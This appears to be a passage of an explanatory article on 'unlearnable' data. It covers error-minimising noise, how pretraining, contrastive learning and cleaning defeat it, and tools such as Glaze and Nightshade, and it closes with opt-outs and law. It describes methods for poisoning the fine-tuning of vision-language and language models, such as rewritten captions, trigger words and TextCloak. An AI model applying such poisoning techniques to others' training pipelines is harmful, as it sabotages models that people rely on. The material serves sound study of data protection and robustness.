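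Cai and colleagues designed FUSE to spread its noise across both fine and coarse patterns, so that filtering out either kind leaves the other. They report that accuracy stays low, often close to guessing, under data augmentation and adversarial training. But both countermeasures predate FUSE, and REM also resisted adversarial training until someone tried a larger radius.

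## Pretrained models and other kinds of data

A trainer can also weaken error-minimising noise without meaning to. In nearly all of the experiments so far, the network starts from random weights and learns from labelled images. Many trainers instead download a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset, then fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own, smaller dataset. This requires fewer labelled images because the network already has features that respond to things like fur, wheels and wings. Those features also make the noise much less effective.

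### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Li, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of networks pretrained on ImageNet, using noised images. The table gives clean test accuracy, averaged over five runs. The last column is for BAIT, a noise they designed for pretrained networks (see below).

| Dataset | Network | Clean images | Error-minimising noise | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 84.10% | 61.82% | 14.40% |
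| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 88.39% | 80.90% | 22.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 55.73% | 55.53% | 20.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11 | 63.62% | 38.10% | 26.64% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 90.96% | 37.55% | 14.37% |
| House numbers | VGG-11 | 93.34% | 56.24% | 17.75% |

Error-minimising noise lowers the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-18 by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it lowers accuracy by 22 points, to 61.82%, which is still far above the 16% to 20% that Huang and colleagues got from the same network with random starting weights. Li, Xu and colleagues write that pretraining nullifies the protection. Their claim is right for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 but too strong for most of the other rows.

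The noise keeps much of its effect on house numbers, probably because features learned from photos of animals and objects are less useful for reading digits. Another test also suggests that pretraining helps the trainer more when the features suit the new pictures. A network pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet reached 48.58% on noised CIFAR-10, while one pretrained on house numbers reached only 28.33%.

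The clean figures are oddly low. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 gets about 95%, so with this recipe pretraining helps only if the images contain noise. But *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* reports a similar weakness with a better recipe. Its pretrained ResNet-18s reached 90% to 95% on clean CIFAR-10 and 42% to 65% with error-minimising noise, depending on which layers stayed fixed during fine-tuning.

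### Why the noise loses its effect

The layers of a ResNet-18 form four groups. Li, Xu and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, one group at a time, until none remained, and trained the network on noised CIFAR-10 after each step. Its clean test accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more groups, so the resistance seems to come from the pretrained weights themselves, and every group contributes to it.

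A network that starts from random weights learns the noise first because it is the easier feature. A pretrained network already has features that separate cats from trucks and needs only a few updates to connect them to the labels. The loss then falls before training does much to develop filters for the noise. Li, Xu and colleagues found that a pretrained network's training accuracy and clean test accuracy rise together, as we would expect if it is learning the content of the images.

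The early layers matter most. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* describes tests in which the trainer loads pretrained weights and freezes some of the groups:

| Frozen groups | Clean images | Error-minimising noise | Autoregressive noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 90.54% | 64.93% | 79.27% |
| Last two | 93.42% | 43.15% | 12.41% |
| None (trained from scratch) | 93.40% | 18.47% | 13.91% |

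The paper's explanation is that the frozen early layers filter out the noise. Natural images have most of their energy in broad shapes. The noise has relatively more of its energy in fine detail, and filters trained on natural images respond weakly to fine detail. When the early layers were frozen, the features of an image and its noised version had a similarity above 0.98 in the first half of the network. In a network trained from scratch on noised images, the similarity fell with depth. Such a network can adjust its early filters until they amplify the noise.

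A further test strengthens this account. A network was pretrained on CIFAR-100 with extra classifiers attached to its early layers, which pushed those layers towards features that predict the class. Accuracy on noised CIFAR-10 was 57.71% with ordinary CIFAR-100 pretraining and 80.57% with the extra classifiers at their strongest setting.

### Computing the noise on a pretrained surrogate

An owner could respond by using a pretrained network as the surrogate. When Li, Xu and colleagues tried this with error-minimising noise, the fine-tuned ResNet-18's accuracy fell only from 61.82% to 59.84% on CIFAR-10, but from 55.53% to 45.20% on CIFAR-100.

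The results in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* are better when the surrogate has the same weights the trainer starts from. With matching weights, accuracy fell to as little as 10% when the trainer froze the last two groups, and to 28% when the trainer froze the first two. With other pretrained weights, accuracy in the second case was at least 45%. That figure is more realistic, because an owner who posts a photo doesn't know which of the many available networks a trainer will download.

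The paper therefore proposes Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC). While the surrogate trains on noised images, a penalty keeps its early features statistically close to those that a frozen reference network computes from the clean images. The program then changes the noise to lower the surrogate's loss, and the noise must do this through early layers that still respond as they would to natural images. Models with ImageNet weights and frozen early layers reached 32.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with SSC noise, compared with 65.19% for error-minimising noise. With the extra classifiers at full strength, accuracy under SSC was 55.29%, so SSC only partly solves the problem.

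### BAIT

BAIT stands for "Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets". It uses class-wise noise, with $\delta^i$ as the pattern for class $i$, and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_{\theta}(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i)\big], \quad i\neq j$$

The right-hand part simulates the trainer, with the surrogate learning to label pictures of cats that carry the cat pattern as "cat". In the left-hand part, the program adds the truck pattern to a picture of a cat and adjusts the pattern until the surrogate labels the picture "truck".

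In the original min-min objective, the cat pattern appears only on cats. A pretrained surrogate soon recognises those cats without the pattern, so the loss is low and optimisation does little to strengthen the pattern. In BAIT, the picture is evidence against the target label, so the loss can fall only if the pattern outweighs the picture. The owner still publishes each image with its own class's pattern, and the image keeps its correct label.

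The program can't solve this exactly, so it looks ahead:

1. It copies the surrogate's weights and trains the copy, with weights $\theta'$, on correctly matched images: $\theta' \leftarrow \theta' - \alpha\nabla_{\theta'} L(f_{\theta'}(x^i+\delta^i), y^i)$.
2. It uses the updated copy to change the noise: $\delta^j \leftarrow \delta^j - \beta\nabla_{\delta^j} L(f_{\theta'}(x^i+\delta^j), y^j)$.
3. It discards the copy and trains the real surrogate for one step with the new noise.

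The noise therefore has to work on a surrogate that has just been trained further on the correct labels. The method allows any number of look-ahead steps, but Li, Xu and colleagues used only one. They also trained a second network to produce the noise and averaged its output over each class to get the patterns.

The choice of wrong class also affects accuracy. The program starts with the class that the surrogate most easily confuses with the right one, moves on to random classes, and ends with the least similar class. On CIFAR-10, using only easily confused classes gave 23.68% accuracy. Adding random classes lowered it to 20.60%, and adding the least similar ones lowered it to 14.40%, not far above guessing.

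BAIT's effectiveness seems to come more from its wrong-class objective than from its pretrained surrogate. When Li, Xu and colleagues computed it on a surrogate with random weights, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached only 22.83% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 20.77% for the standard pretrained surrogate. Giving error-minimising noise a pretrained surrogate, with no other change, helped much less. BAIT also works on networks trained from scratch, reducing their accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%.

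It has been tested less thoroughly against countermeasures than the noises in the previous section. Li, Xu and colleagues tested only Cutout, CutMix, Mixup and JPEG compression. Of the three augmentations, Mixup raised accuracy the most, to 21.08%. JPEG compression raised it to 27.48% at quality 20 and 68.08% at quality 10, compared with 73.95% for clean images at quality 10. The paper and its appendices have no results for adversarial training, orthogonal projection, greyscale conversion or purification.

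Projection is the most obvious missing test, because it undoes class-wise error-minimising noise almost completely. BAIT is also class-wise, and a linear classifier may well find its patterns just as easily. Until someone tests BAIT against projection, the 14.40% result applies only to a trainer who has a pretrained network but makes no serious effort to clean the data.

### Training without labels

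Both forms of error-minimising noise work by linking a pattern to a label. Training without labels does not optimise the network to learn this link.

Contrastive learning is a common way to do that. SimCLR, one of the best-known versions, makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to give those two copies similar features and copies of other images different ones. A pattern that all cats share doesn't help the network match two copies of one particular cat photo, so the network has to use the picture itself. Afterwards, the trainer freezes the network and trains a linear layer on its features to predict the labels.

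Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, compared this with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Their error-minimising noise had one pattern per image.

| Noise | Ordinary training with labels | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.79% | 90.04% |
| Error-minimising | 14.74% | 89.79% |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 19.23% | 88.93% |
| Unlearnable Contrastive Learning | 92.86% | 47.78% |
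| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.67% | 52.38% |

Error-minimising noise lowers SimCLR's accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. SimSiam, another contrastive method, did slightly better with noised images (91.43%) than with clean ones (90.59%). Training without labels may not be the only reason the noise has so little effect. SimCLR usually shifts the colours of its training images and turns some copies grey, and greyscale conversion alone removes most of this noise's effect.

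According to Ren and colleagues, the trainer can use the protected images for both stages, so this doesn't require a clean dataset. But training takes longer. They ran the contrastive stage for 1,000 epochs and the linear layer for another 100, compared with 200 for ordinary training.

Unlearnable Contrastive Learning, a method from 2022, has the opposite weakness. Its noise lowers the contrastive loss without using labels, so the noise patterns of different classes are mixed together. A network that trains with labels can't use these patterns as a shortcut, so it learns from the pictures instead.

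Ren and colleagues' own noise, Transferable Unlearnable Examples (TUE), combines the two kinds of shortcut. They keep the alternating loop but minimise the contrastive loss plus a term that measures how well the noise separates the classes:

$$L_S = \text{average over pairs of classes } i,j \text{ of } \ \frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{ij}}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the average distance of class $i$'s patterns from their centre, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of classes $i$ and $j$. If $\sigma$ is 1 for both classes and their centres are 4 units apart, the ratio is 0.5. Halving both spreads or doubling the distance between the centres lowers it to 0.25. A low value means the clusters are tight and far apart, so even a linear classifier can separate them.

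The clusters also make the noise easier to reuse. Ren and colleagues gave each image a pattern made for another image of the same class. With error-minimising noise, accuracy rose from 15.88% to 30.74%, but with TUE it stayed at about 10%. An owner can therefore put existing TUE patterns on new photos, or blend two patterns to make a new one.

However, 52.38% accuracy after SimCLR is still much better than guessing, and the owner had an unrealistic advantage in this test because Ren and colleagues computed the noise with the same contrastive method that the trainer then used. TUE also gives almost no protection against ordinary fine-tuning of a pretrained network. In Li, Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on TUE images reached 82.72% accuracy, compared with 84.10% on clean images. TUE protected the data least of the six earlier methods they tried.

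### Models that take pictures and text

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. It is pretrained on a huge collection of pictures with text, and trainers then adapt it to their own purposes. A data owner who wants to interfere with this adaptation can alter the text as well as the pixels. Two papers from 2026 suggest that pixel noise alone does very little.

In *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Pixel*, Yi, Zong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 100 photos of Donald Trump mixed into a general set of captioned pictures. They then asked it to name the person in 200 other photos of Trump. When the 100 training photos were clean, the model named him correctly 97% of the time. Adding error-minimising noise to those photos lowered this only to 95%.

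Their own method uses a language model to rewrite the captions and doesn't change the pixels. In the stronger variant, the language model replaces Trump's name with Joe Biden's. After fine-tuning on 20 or more photos captioned this way, the model never identified Trump correctly. After five, it was right 27% of the time, compared with 70% after five clean photos. The method also reduced correct identification to 0% in 10 of 11 tests with other pairs of celebrities. Combining the rewritten captions with pixel noise usually weakened the protection. For photos of Angelina Jolie with captions that named Johnny Depp, the noise raised the model's accuracy from 0% to 97.8%.

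Yi and colleagues say that their captions contain no factual misinformation, but a caption that names only Biden is at best misleading under a photo of Trump. The method is closer to mislabelling an image than to adding error-minimising noise. It also fails if the trainer replaces the captions with newly generated ones.

*To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original idea. Its method, MMGuard, adds pixel noise within 8/255 and inserts a few trigger words into the question, choosing both to lower the surrogate's training loss. It also steers the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to each word of the answer. One variant pushes attention towards the trigger words and the most heavily altered parts of the picture. The trigger words and the noise will be absent from clean test data.

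They prove that this makes the model's attention differ between protected and clean inputs. The result is almost true by construction, since a model can't attend to trigger words that clean inputs don't contain. The proof doesn't establish how many more questions the model will get wrong.

The experiments cover nine open models with 2 to 11 billion weights and six datasets of questions about pictures, each with 612 to 1,793 training examples. On the five models least related to the surrogates, the two main variants mostly lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Pixel noise alone was less reliable and raised accuracy by 4.8 points in one case. Chance alone can shift a score by several points on test sets this small (153 to 451 questions), but it is unlikely to explain why MMGuard lowered accuracy for every combination of model and dataset.

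Most trainers would still gain from the protected data. Gemma-3, a model with 4 billion weights, correctly answered 54.5% of questions about text in pictures before fine-tuning, 83.0% after fine-tuning on clean examples, and 75.5% after fine-tuning on protected ones. Where clean fine-tuning helped less, the protection could cancel the gain. On questions about everyday scenes, InternVL3.5 rose from 54.9% to 60.8% with clean data but stayed at 54.9% with protected data.

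The protection is also now visible. Human and AI judges rated the text's naturalness on a three-point scale at 2.86 without the trigger words and about 2.0 with them. Cleaning both the pictures and the text reduced MMGuard's effect to less than 4 points.

### Text on its own

An owner can't shift a word by 8/255, so methods for text have to replace, insert or rewrite words. *Make Text Unlearnable*, which adapts the alternating loop, replaces them. A language model represents each word $w$ as a list of numbers $e(w)$, its embedding, and the program can calculate the gradient of the loss for those numbers. It picks the replacement $s$ with the lowest value of

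$$(e(s)-e(w))\cdot\nabla_{e(w)}L$$

which estimates how much the swap would change the loss. RegText, from *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024), inserts words without using a model at all. It looks for words that are rare but typical of the task, using word counts and a measure of how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. In film reviews, for example, the name "Nolan" came out as a suitable word.

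Both methods give a classifier a shortcut to a label such as "positive review". Current language models mostly learn to write answers, so there is no fixed set of labels for the words to predict. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, using six datasets of questions and programming tasks. Average accuracy after fine-tuning on clean text was 69.4%. Error-minimising word replacement lowered it by 1.9 points and RegText by 1.8. Adding five random tokens (words or parts of words) to each question lowered it by 1.7 to 2.7 points.

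TextCloak abandons minimising the training loss. Zhao, Ma and colleagues argue that a language model's prior knowledge makes a low training loss a poor predictor of its performance on clean questions. They return to the owner's original goal, which Huang and colleagues had replaced because each evaluation requires training a network. Fine-tuning an existing model on a small batch takes little enough compute to repeat for each evaluation.

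A language model rewrites the questions in a batch, leaving the answers unchanged, and produces four versions. The program fine-tunes a fresh copy of the surrogate on each version and measures the copy's loss on clean questions. It then rewards the rewriting model with

$$r = L_{\text{clean}} + \min(S_{\text{meaning}}-0.9,\,0) + \min(S_{\text{fluency}}-0.9,\,0)$$

The last two terms penalise new text that strays too far from the original meaning or is less fluent. Reinforcement learning trains the rewriting model to favour versions that receive a higher reward than the others in their group.

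TextCloak lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy by 17.7 points, to 51.7%, which is below the 58.3% the model got with no fine-tuning. Two datasets account for about three quarters of the drop. Accuracy fell from 91.9% to 37.7% on school science questions and from 67.3% to 41.2% on medical ones. On mathematics, it fell only from 38.5% to 34.5%.

Qwen3-8B was also the surrogate, so these conditions favour TextCloak. The results vary a lot across the eight other models, which have 4 to 20 billion weights. On a general-knowledge test, TextCloak cut Qwen3-14B's score from 55.6% to 16.5%, but adding random tokens to the end of each question cut it to 12.3%. On reading comprehension, Mistral-7B lost only 1.3 points.

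Some of the lost accuracy may come from wrongly formatted answers rather than missing knowledge. Phi-4 scored 11.2% on the reading questions before fine-tuning, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options, probably because it gave many answers in the wrong format. Fine-tuning on clean text would teach it the expected format, and protected text might interfere with that.

TextCloak does much more damage than error-minimising noise when only some of the data is protected. In a mixture of 20% protected and 80% clean science questions, it lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 49.2%, while error-minimising noise on 20% of the images lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by less than a percentage point. TextCloak damages what the model learns from other people's text, so it is closer to sabotage. A trainer who checks the result can go back to the original model, which already answered 78.7%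 of the science questions correctly.

### Pretraining at frontier scale

None of these experiments covers pretraining at the scale of current frontier models. The tests on language and vision-language models all fine-tune a pretrained open model with at most 20 billion weights. Zhao, Tan and colleagues say they didn't test pretraining a vision-language model on mostly protected data, which they consider uneconomical for the kind of data they want to protect.

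Fine-tuning results are a poor basis for predicting what would happen in pretraining. The datasets in the MMGuard tests have fewer than 2,000 training examples each, while vision-language models train on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs. One person's photos would be a tiny share of such a collection, and error-minimising noise does little to a model's overall accuracy even when 80% of the images carry it. Zhao, Ma and colleagues got much stronger effects from a 20% share, but 20% of a pretraining collection would be tens of millions of examples.

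## What the method offers data owners

People who want their pictures "excluded from training" may want nobody to collect them, may accept collection as long as no model learns from them, or may want a company to remove their influence from a model it has already trained. Error-minimising noise aims only to prevent models from learning from collected pictures. A company that downloads a protected photo can still look at it, store it and pass it on, and the noise has no effect on models already trained on unprotected copies.

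Owners also can't confirm that the noise worked. They can train their own network on the altered pictures, as researchers do, but the result holds only for that network and training method. The trainer's model is usually private. If it's public and fails to recognise someone, the noise may have worked, or the trainer may never have found the protected photos. If the model does recognise them, that is clearer evidence that the noise failed, but by then it's too late to change the photos.

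How much the noise can do also depends on who the owner is and what else is online.

### An organisation that releases a whole dataset

Suppose a museum puts 50,000 labelled photos of its collection online for people to browse, and wants to charge companies that train on them. It writes the labels itself, so it knows which label to tie each photo's noise to, and it can alter every photo without anyone else's help. If it has never published the photos before, it also holds the only clean copies.

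The most impressive experiments used these conditions. A company that trained a classifier from scratch on the museum's photos, without checking them, would get a nearly useless model. If it did check them, it could detect the noise with a linear classifier and remove most of it by compressing the photos. A company that started from a pretrained network might weaken the noise's effect by accident.

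The museum could still use the noised photos as a free preview and sell access to the clean ones, as photo agencies do with watermarked samples. It could also make people register and accept a licence before they download anything. Unlike the noise, this would give the museum an identifiable person to sue if the licence were broken.

### One person in a face recogniser

A person who posts photos of herself doesn't choose the label a company gives them, but she doesn't need to know it. Oh and colleagues point out that computing the noise only requires knowing which photos show the same person, so any number will do as a label.

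It is difficult for someone to protect every photo of herself, because friends, employers and event photographers also post pictures of her, and all of them would have to add the noise. Most adults also already have years of unprotected photos online.

If a data owner somehow had no photos online without the noise, the noise could make a recogniser trained on her photos much worse at naming her, as it did for the fifty protected people in Huang and colleagues' face study. It would do little against a face-search service, which compares new photos with stored ones and doesn't need to train on hers.

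Fawkes and LowKey are designed for this situation. They alter a photo so that several known face-recognition networks compute misleading features for it, aiming to mislead the company's network too. If this works, a clean photo of her no longer matches the stored ones. These alterations are closer to ordinary adversarial examples than to error-minimising noise.

### Why the trainer can wait

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit et al., 2021) argues that altering photos can't protect people from facial recognition for long. The owner can't change a photo after someone has scraped it, so the alteration has to fool every model that anyone later applies to it. The trainer can keep the photos until a model appears that the alteration doesn't fool.

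Owners can't rely on answering each countermeasure with better noise, because the trainer can ignore the new photos and keep using the old ones. Faces change slowly, so a model trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the argument on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, they protected all of one celebrity's online photos and measured how often the system misidentified that person in clean photos. They averaged the results over 20 celebrities. The tools did work at first. With an ordinary network, the error rate was 55% to 77% for protected people and 8% for unprotected people.

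The researchers then tested a trainer who knows about the tools. Fawkes and LowKey are public, since few people could use them otherwise, so a trainer can run them too. The researchers made altered copies of other celebrities' photos and trained the network to give the clean and altered versions similar features. The network then made no more errors on protected people than on anyone else. They also trained a detector for altered photos. It found 99.8% of them, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered.

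A trainer who has never heard of the tools can simply use a different network. The dates in the table are release dates.

| Tool | Networks it fooled | Networks it didn't fool |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | WebFace, which its developers had used to compute the noise | All the others |
| Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | Celeb1M, VGG-Face, FaceNet, ArcFace | MagFace (March 2021), CLIP (January 2021) |
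| LowKey (January 2021) | All the standard face networks, including MagFace | CLIP |

The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a general-purpose network from OpenAI, on faces. Half a million people had downloaded Fawkes 0.3 by April 2021, and it protected them against only one of the networks in the test.

The release dates don't quite fit the idea that a trainer must wait for newer networks. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey, so these results show that the noise fails against unfamiliar networks, whether or not they are newer. That is worse for the owner, because the trainer may not have to wait. A separate test is better evidence that waiting helps the trainer. Adversarial examples computed on image classifiers that were among the best in 2015 fooled other networks from that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

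Upgrading didn't help either. Fawkes 1.0 gave an error rate of 100% on Celeb1M when it covered all of a person's photos, but 6% when half of the photos carried the older version. One unprotected photo was enough to break the protection. A trainer can therefore collect only photos posted before the first of these tools came out and match new pictures against them.

A trainer can resist the tools without losing accuracy. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the most accurate network first and used the robust one only when the first was unsure, which happened for fewer than 2% of clean photos. The combined system was at least as accurate as the best single network.

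None of these tests used error-minimising noise. The argument still applies because it depends on the owner releasing the data before the trainer chooses a method, not on how the owner computes the noise. Later research on error-minimising noise fits the argument well, since robust versions withstood adversarial training only until someone trained with a larger perturbation radius.

The argument is weaker for data that loses its value quickly. If a shop's product photos are useful for only one season, a year's delay might be enough protection. But the original error-minimising noise doesn't provide that delay, because greyscale conversion and JPEG compression, which both counter it, existed long before it did.

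### One artist in a web-scale collection

An illustrator with 300 drawings online is in the weakest position. A company might train an image generator on those drawings and 600 million other pictures, in which case only about one training picture in two million would be the illustrator's.

A generator learns from captions rather than fixed classes. The captions might come from the illustrator's own page, another site that reposted the drawing, or an AI model the company uses to describe its pictures, so she can't know what to tie the noise to. Nearly everyone who has ever posted a picture of a dragon would have to cooperate to stop the generator from learning to draw dragons. Clean copies of her older work are probably in existing datasets too.

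The results on partly protected datasets give an individual artist no reason to expect any benefit from error-minimising noise, and artists have mostly turned to other tools. According to Scientific American, in 2022 artists began e-mailing the computer scientists Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, who had helped create Fawkes, to ask if it could protect their style. It couldn't, so Zhao and Zheng developed Glaze and later Nightshade. The two tools have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times in total, according to the LightShed project's website.

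### Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze tries to stop style mimicry, which is a narrower aim than keeping pictures out of training. In style mimicry, someone fine-tunes an existing image generator on perhaps 10 to 20 pictures by one artist so that it imitates that artist. A single artist can defend against this much more easily than against web-scale training, because she can protect most or all of the pictures that the imitator will use.

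Generators such as Stable Diffusion convert each picture's pixels into a shorter list of numbers and learn from that list. Glaze alters the pixels so that the numbers correspond to a different style. In an example from the Glaze website, people see a realistic charcoal portrait while the model receives something like a Jackson Pollock painting. A model fine-tuned on such portraits learns the wrong style. Glaze does little to protect styles that the generator has already learned, such as Van Gogh's.

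*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) is meant to damage the image generator itself, for everyone who uses it. It relies on the fact that even an enormous dataset has relatively few pictures of any one thing. In a popular collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the concepts checked each appear in the captions of fewer than 240,000 pictures. Someone who wants to spoil one of these concepts has to outweigh only those pictures.

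One way to poison an image generator is to put false captions on its training pictures, such as "dog" on pictures of cats. This took 500 to 1,000 pictures per concept, and a trainer could easily spot the false captions. Nightshade keeps the caption true and alters the picture. For example, it changes a picture captioned "car" so that the model computes the features of a cow. After training on 50 of these pictures, Stable Diffusion XL was likely to draw a cow when asked for a car.

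Fifty pictures can outweigh so many because ordinary pictures of cars differ from one another, so their effects on the model partly cancel, while the altered ones all change the model in the same direction. Companies also often update an existing model with newly collected pictures instead of starting again, so new pictures can have an influence out of proportion to their share of the whole collection. The damage spread to related concepts, and after about 250 separate attacks, the model could no longer produce meaningful images.

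Error-minimising noise gives a classifier an easy clue to the correct label, whereas Glaze and Nightshade give an image generator false content under a true caption. These two tools are more like Fowl and colleagues' error-maximising noise, which put cat features into pictures that kept the label "dog". They aren't interchangeable with error-minimising noise, and Zhao said Nightshade couldn't interfere with classifiers at all, according to University of Chicago Magazine.

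Nightshade also can't help with pictures that companies already have, as Shan confirmed to The Markup (2023).

### How well these tools survive removal

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures from each of ten artists. People then compared the resulting images with those from a model fine-tuned on unprotected pictures. If the protection had no effect, each model should win about half of the comparisons.

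The best countermeasure was to add random noise to a picture and then run it through a standard tool for enlarging images, which removes both the random and the protective noise. With this countermeasure, the model trained on protected pictures won more than 40% of comparisons for the median artist, whichever protection tool the artist had used. Even without a countermeasure, Glaze lost much of its effect when the researchers used a common fine-tuning program instead of the one from Glaze's own tests. People then preferred the images from protected pictures 30% of the time.

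Glaze's developers changed the tool in version 2.1 to resist this attack. The website now offers version 2.2, but pictures that artists treated with older versions and posted are as exposed as before.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built *LightShed*, which detects the noise and then removes it. They used the public tools to make protected pictures and trained a network to recognise what the tools add. The network identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. It also estimates the noise in each picture, and subtracting that estimate cleans the picture. They report that LightShed works across several tools, including Glaze. Foerster said in a University of Cambridge news item that artists who use tools like Nightshade "are still at risk".

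Fawkes and LowKey had the same weakness. Glaze's developers keep its code secret to make such attacks harder, but a trainer can attack it just by running the program on their own pictures and comparing the results. The code for error-minimising noise is public, so a trainer could build a detector for it in the same way. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a secret random element for each user might prevent this, but they call designing such a tool an open problem, and the tool wouldn't stop a trainer who waits.

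*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) describes tests on six related tools meant to stop people from editing a photo with AI. Adding a little random noise to the protected photo and then cleaning it with a program called EditorClean largely neutralised the protections. Because the tests covered editing rather than training, they give no direct evidence about unlearnable data, but they add to the evidence that faint noise rarely survives processing by a good image model.

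The Glaze website itself calls the tool "not a permanent solution" and describes it as a stopgap until the law catches up. The American Genius quotes a similar admission about Nightshade. The developers and their critics disagree about whether temporary protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues think it can leave artists worse off, because some will post work they would otherwise have kept private. The answer may depend on the artist. An illustrator who has to post her work to get commissions loses little by adding Glaze, apart from some visible marks on flat colours. Someone who posts only because they trust the tool is taking a risk they don't know about.

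### Can a higher cost deter trainers?

The best argument for imperfect noise is that it can help data owners even if some people can defeat it. Nightshade's developers say they aim to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until paying for licences becomes a reasonable alternative, as MediaNama (2024) reports. The same argument could apply to error-minimising noise.

The method deters a trainer only if cleaning a picture costs more than the picture is worth to them, or more than a licence. Shan and colleagues report that the first version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or $600,000, which is $4 an hour. If cleaning a picture with a generative model took one second, cleaning twelve million pictures would cost about $13,000 at that rate. That is roughly a tenth of a cent each, which is less than any artist could charge for a licence.

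Cleaning a collection of 600 million pictures at the same rate would cost about $670,000, more than Stable Diffusion's original training cost. But a trainer with a reliable detector could clean only the protected pictures. If those were 1% of the collection, cleaning would cost about $6,700, plus the cost of running the detector. Against the original error-minimising noise, the trainer could instead use JPEG compression, which costs almost nothing.

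When protected pictures make up only a small share of a web-scale collection, many trainers would discard them rather than clean them. For owners who want to be left out, this may be the most realistic benefit of the noise, and it doesn't require the noise to stop any model from learning from the pictures. But a trainer willing to discard protected pictures would probably also respect a "do not train" tag, which is easier to add and leaves the picture unchanged.

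Deterrence also assumes that the trainer weighs costs. AsiaOne's *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (2026) describes a man who copied an entire art site as part of a "fun project". He wrote that it cost him ten dollars, according to PCWPlus.hu's *Egy Reddit-felhasználó azt állítja, sikeresen ellopta a Cara teljes adatbázisát*.

### Opt-outs, the law and access limits

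The site in that story was Cara, which the photographer Zhang Jingna founded for artists who don't want their work used for AI. It has 1.5 million registered users. Its pages carry "NoAI" tags, which mark the images as off-limits to scrapers. Nanda (2026), in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats*, reports that people still scraped the site three times in August 2026.

*作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找* (林, 2026) describes three scrapes. The first, on 13 August, took about 12 million images. Two days later, someone else collected about 9 million links to images. The third, on 22 August, took about 123,000 images along with users' names, locations, comments and posts. The first scraper apologised and deleted his dataset. The list of links stayed on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, which said the list contained only the addresses of public images, not copies.

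The first scrape cost Zhang "a few thousand dollars" in server fees, hundreds of times what the scraper said he had paid. According to Nanda, the second scraper had never done this before and used generative AI to help. Error-minimising noise wouldn't have prevented the scrapes or the server fees. It might have made the images less useful for training a classifier, but the scrapers wanted to train image generators. Adding noise to images also can't protect users' names and locations.

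Tags fail because they depend on goodwill, and Shan and colleagues add that nobody outside a company can verify whether it obeyed them. Tags are more useful where they have legal force, and the European Union has gone furthest in providing it. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which includes collecting training data, unless the rightholder has reserved that use. For works published online, the reservation has to be machine-readable. Research organisations and museums may mine works for scientific research even if the rightholder has made a reservation. The EU's AI Act also requires companies offering general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

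This reservation is the closest thing to a right not to have one's work collected, but the artist has to make it in a form that scrapers can read, often on a platform whose code she doesn't control. A copy on someone else's site may not carry it, and it does little against an anonymous hobbyist. Platforms can help with the first problem by changing their defaults. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, reports that ArtStation, a large portfolio site, is making protection against AI training the default.

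Data owners have less legal protection elsewhere. Nanda writes that scraping public data for AI training isn't clearly illegal in the United States. Singapore's data protection authority said in July 2026 that developers of generative AI may scrape publicly available personal data without consent, but that they must consider carefully whether data behind a paywall or a registration page still counts as public.

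Lawsuits have won money for owners, most notably Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. May (2026), in *What does the biggest AI copyright payout in history actually change*, finds that the details of the settlement are less reassuring than its size. The case depended on the company having downloaded books from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement doesn't establish that companies need a licence to train. Licences work best for owners who hold something large, valuable and hard to get elsewhere, like the museum with its unpublished photos.

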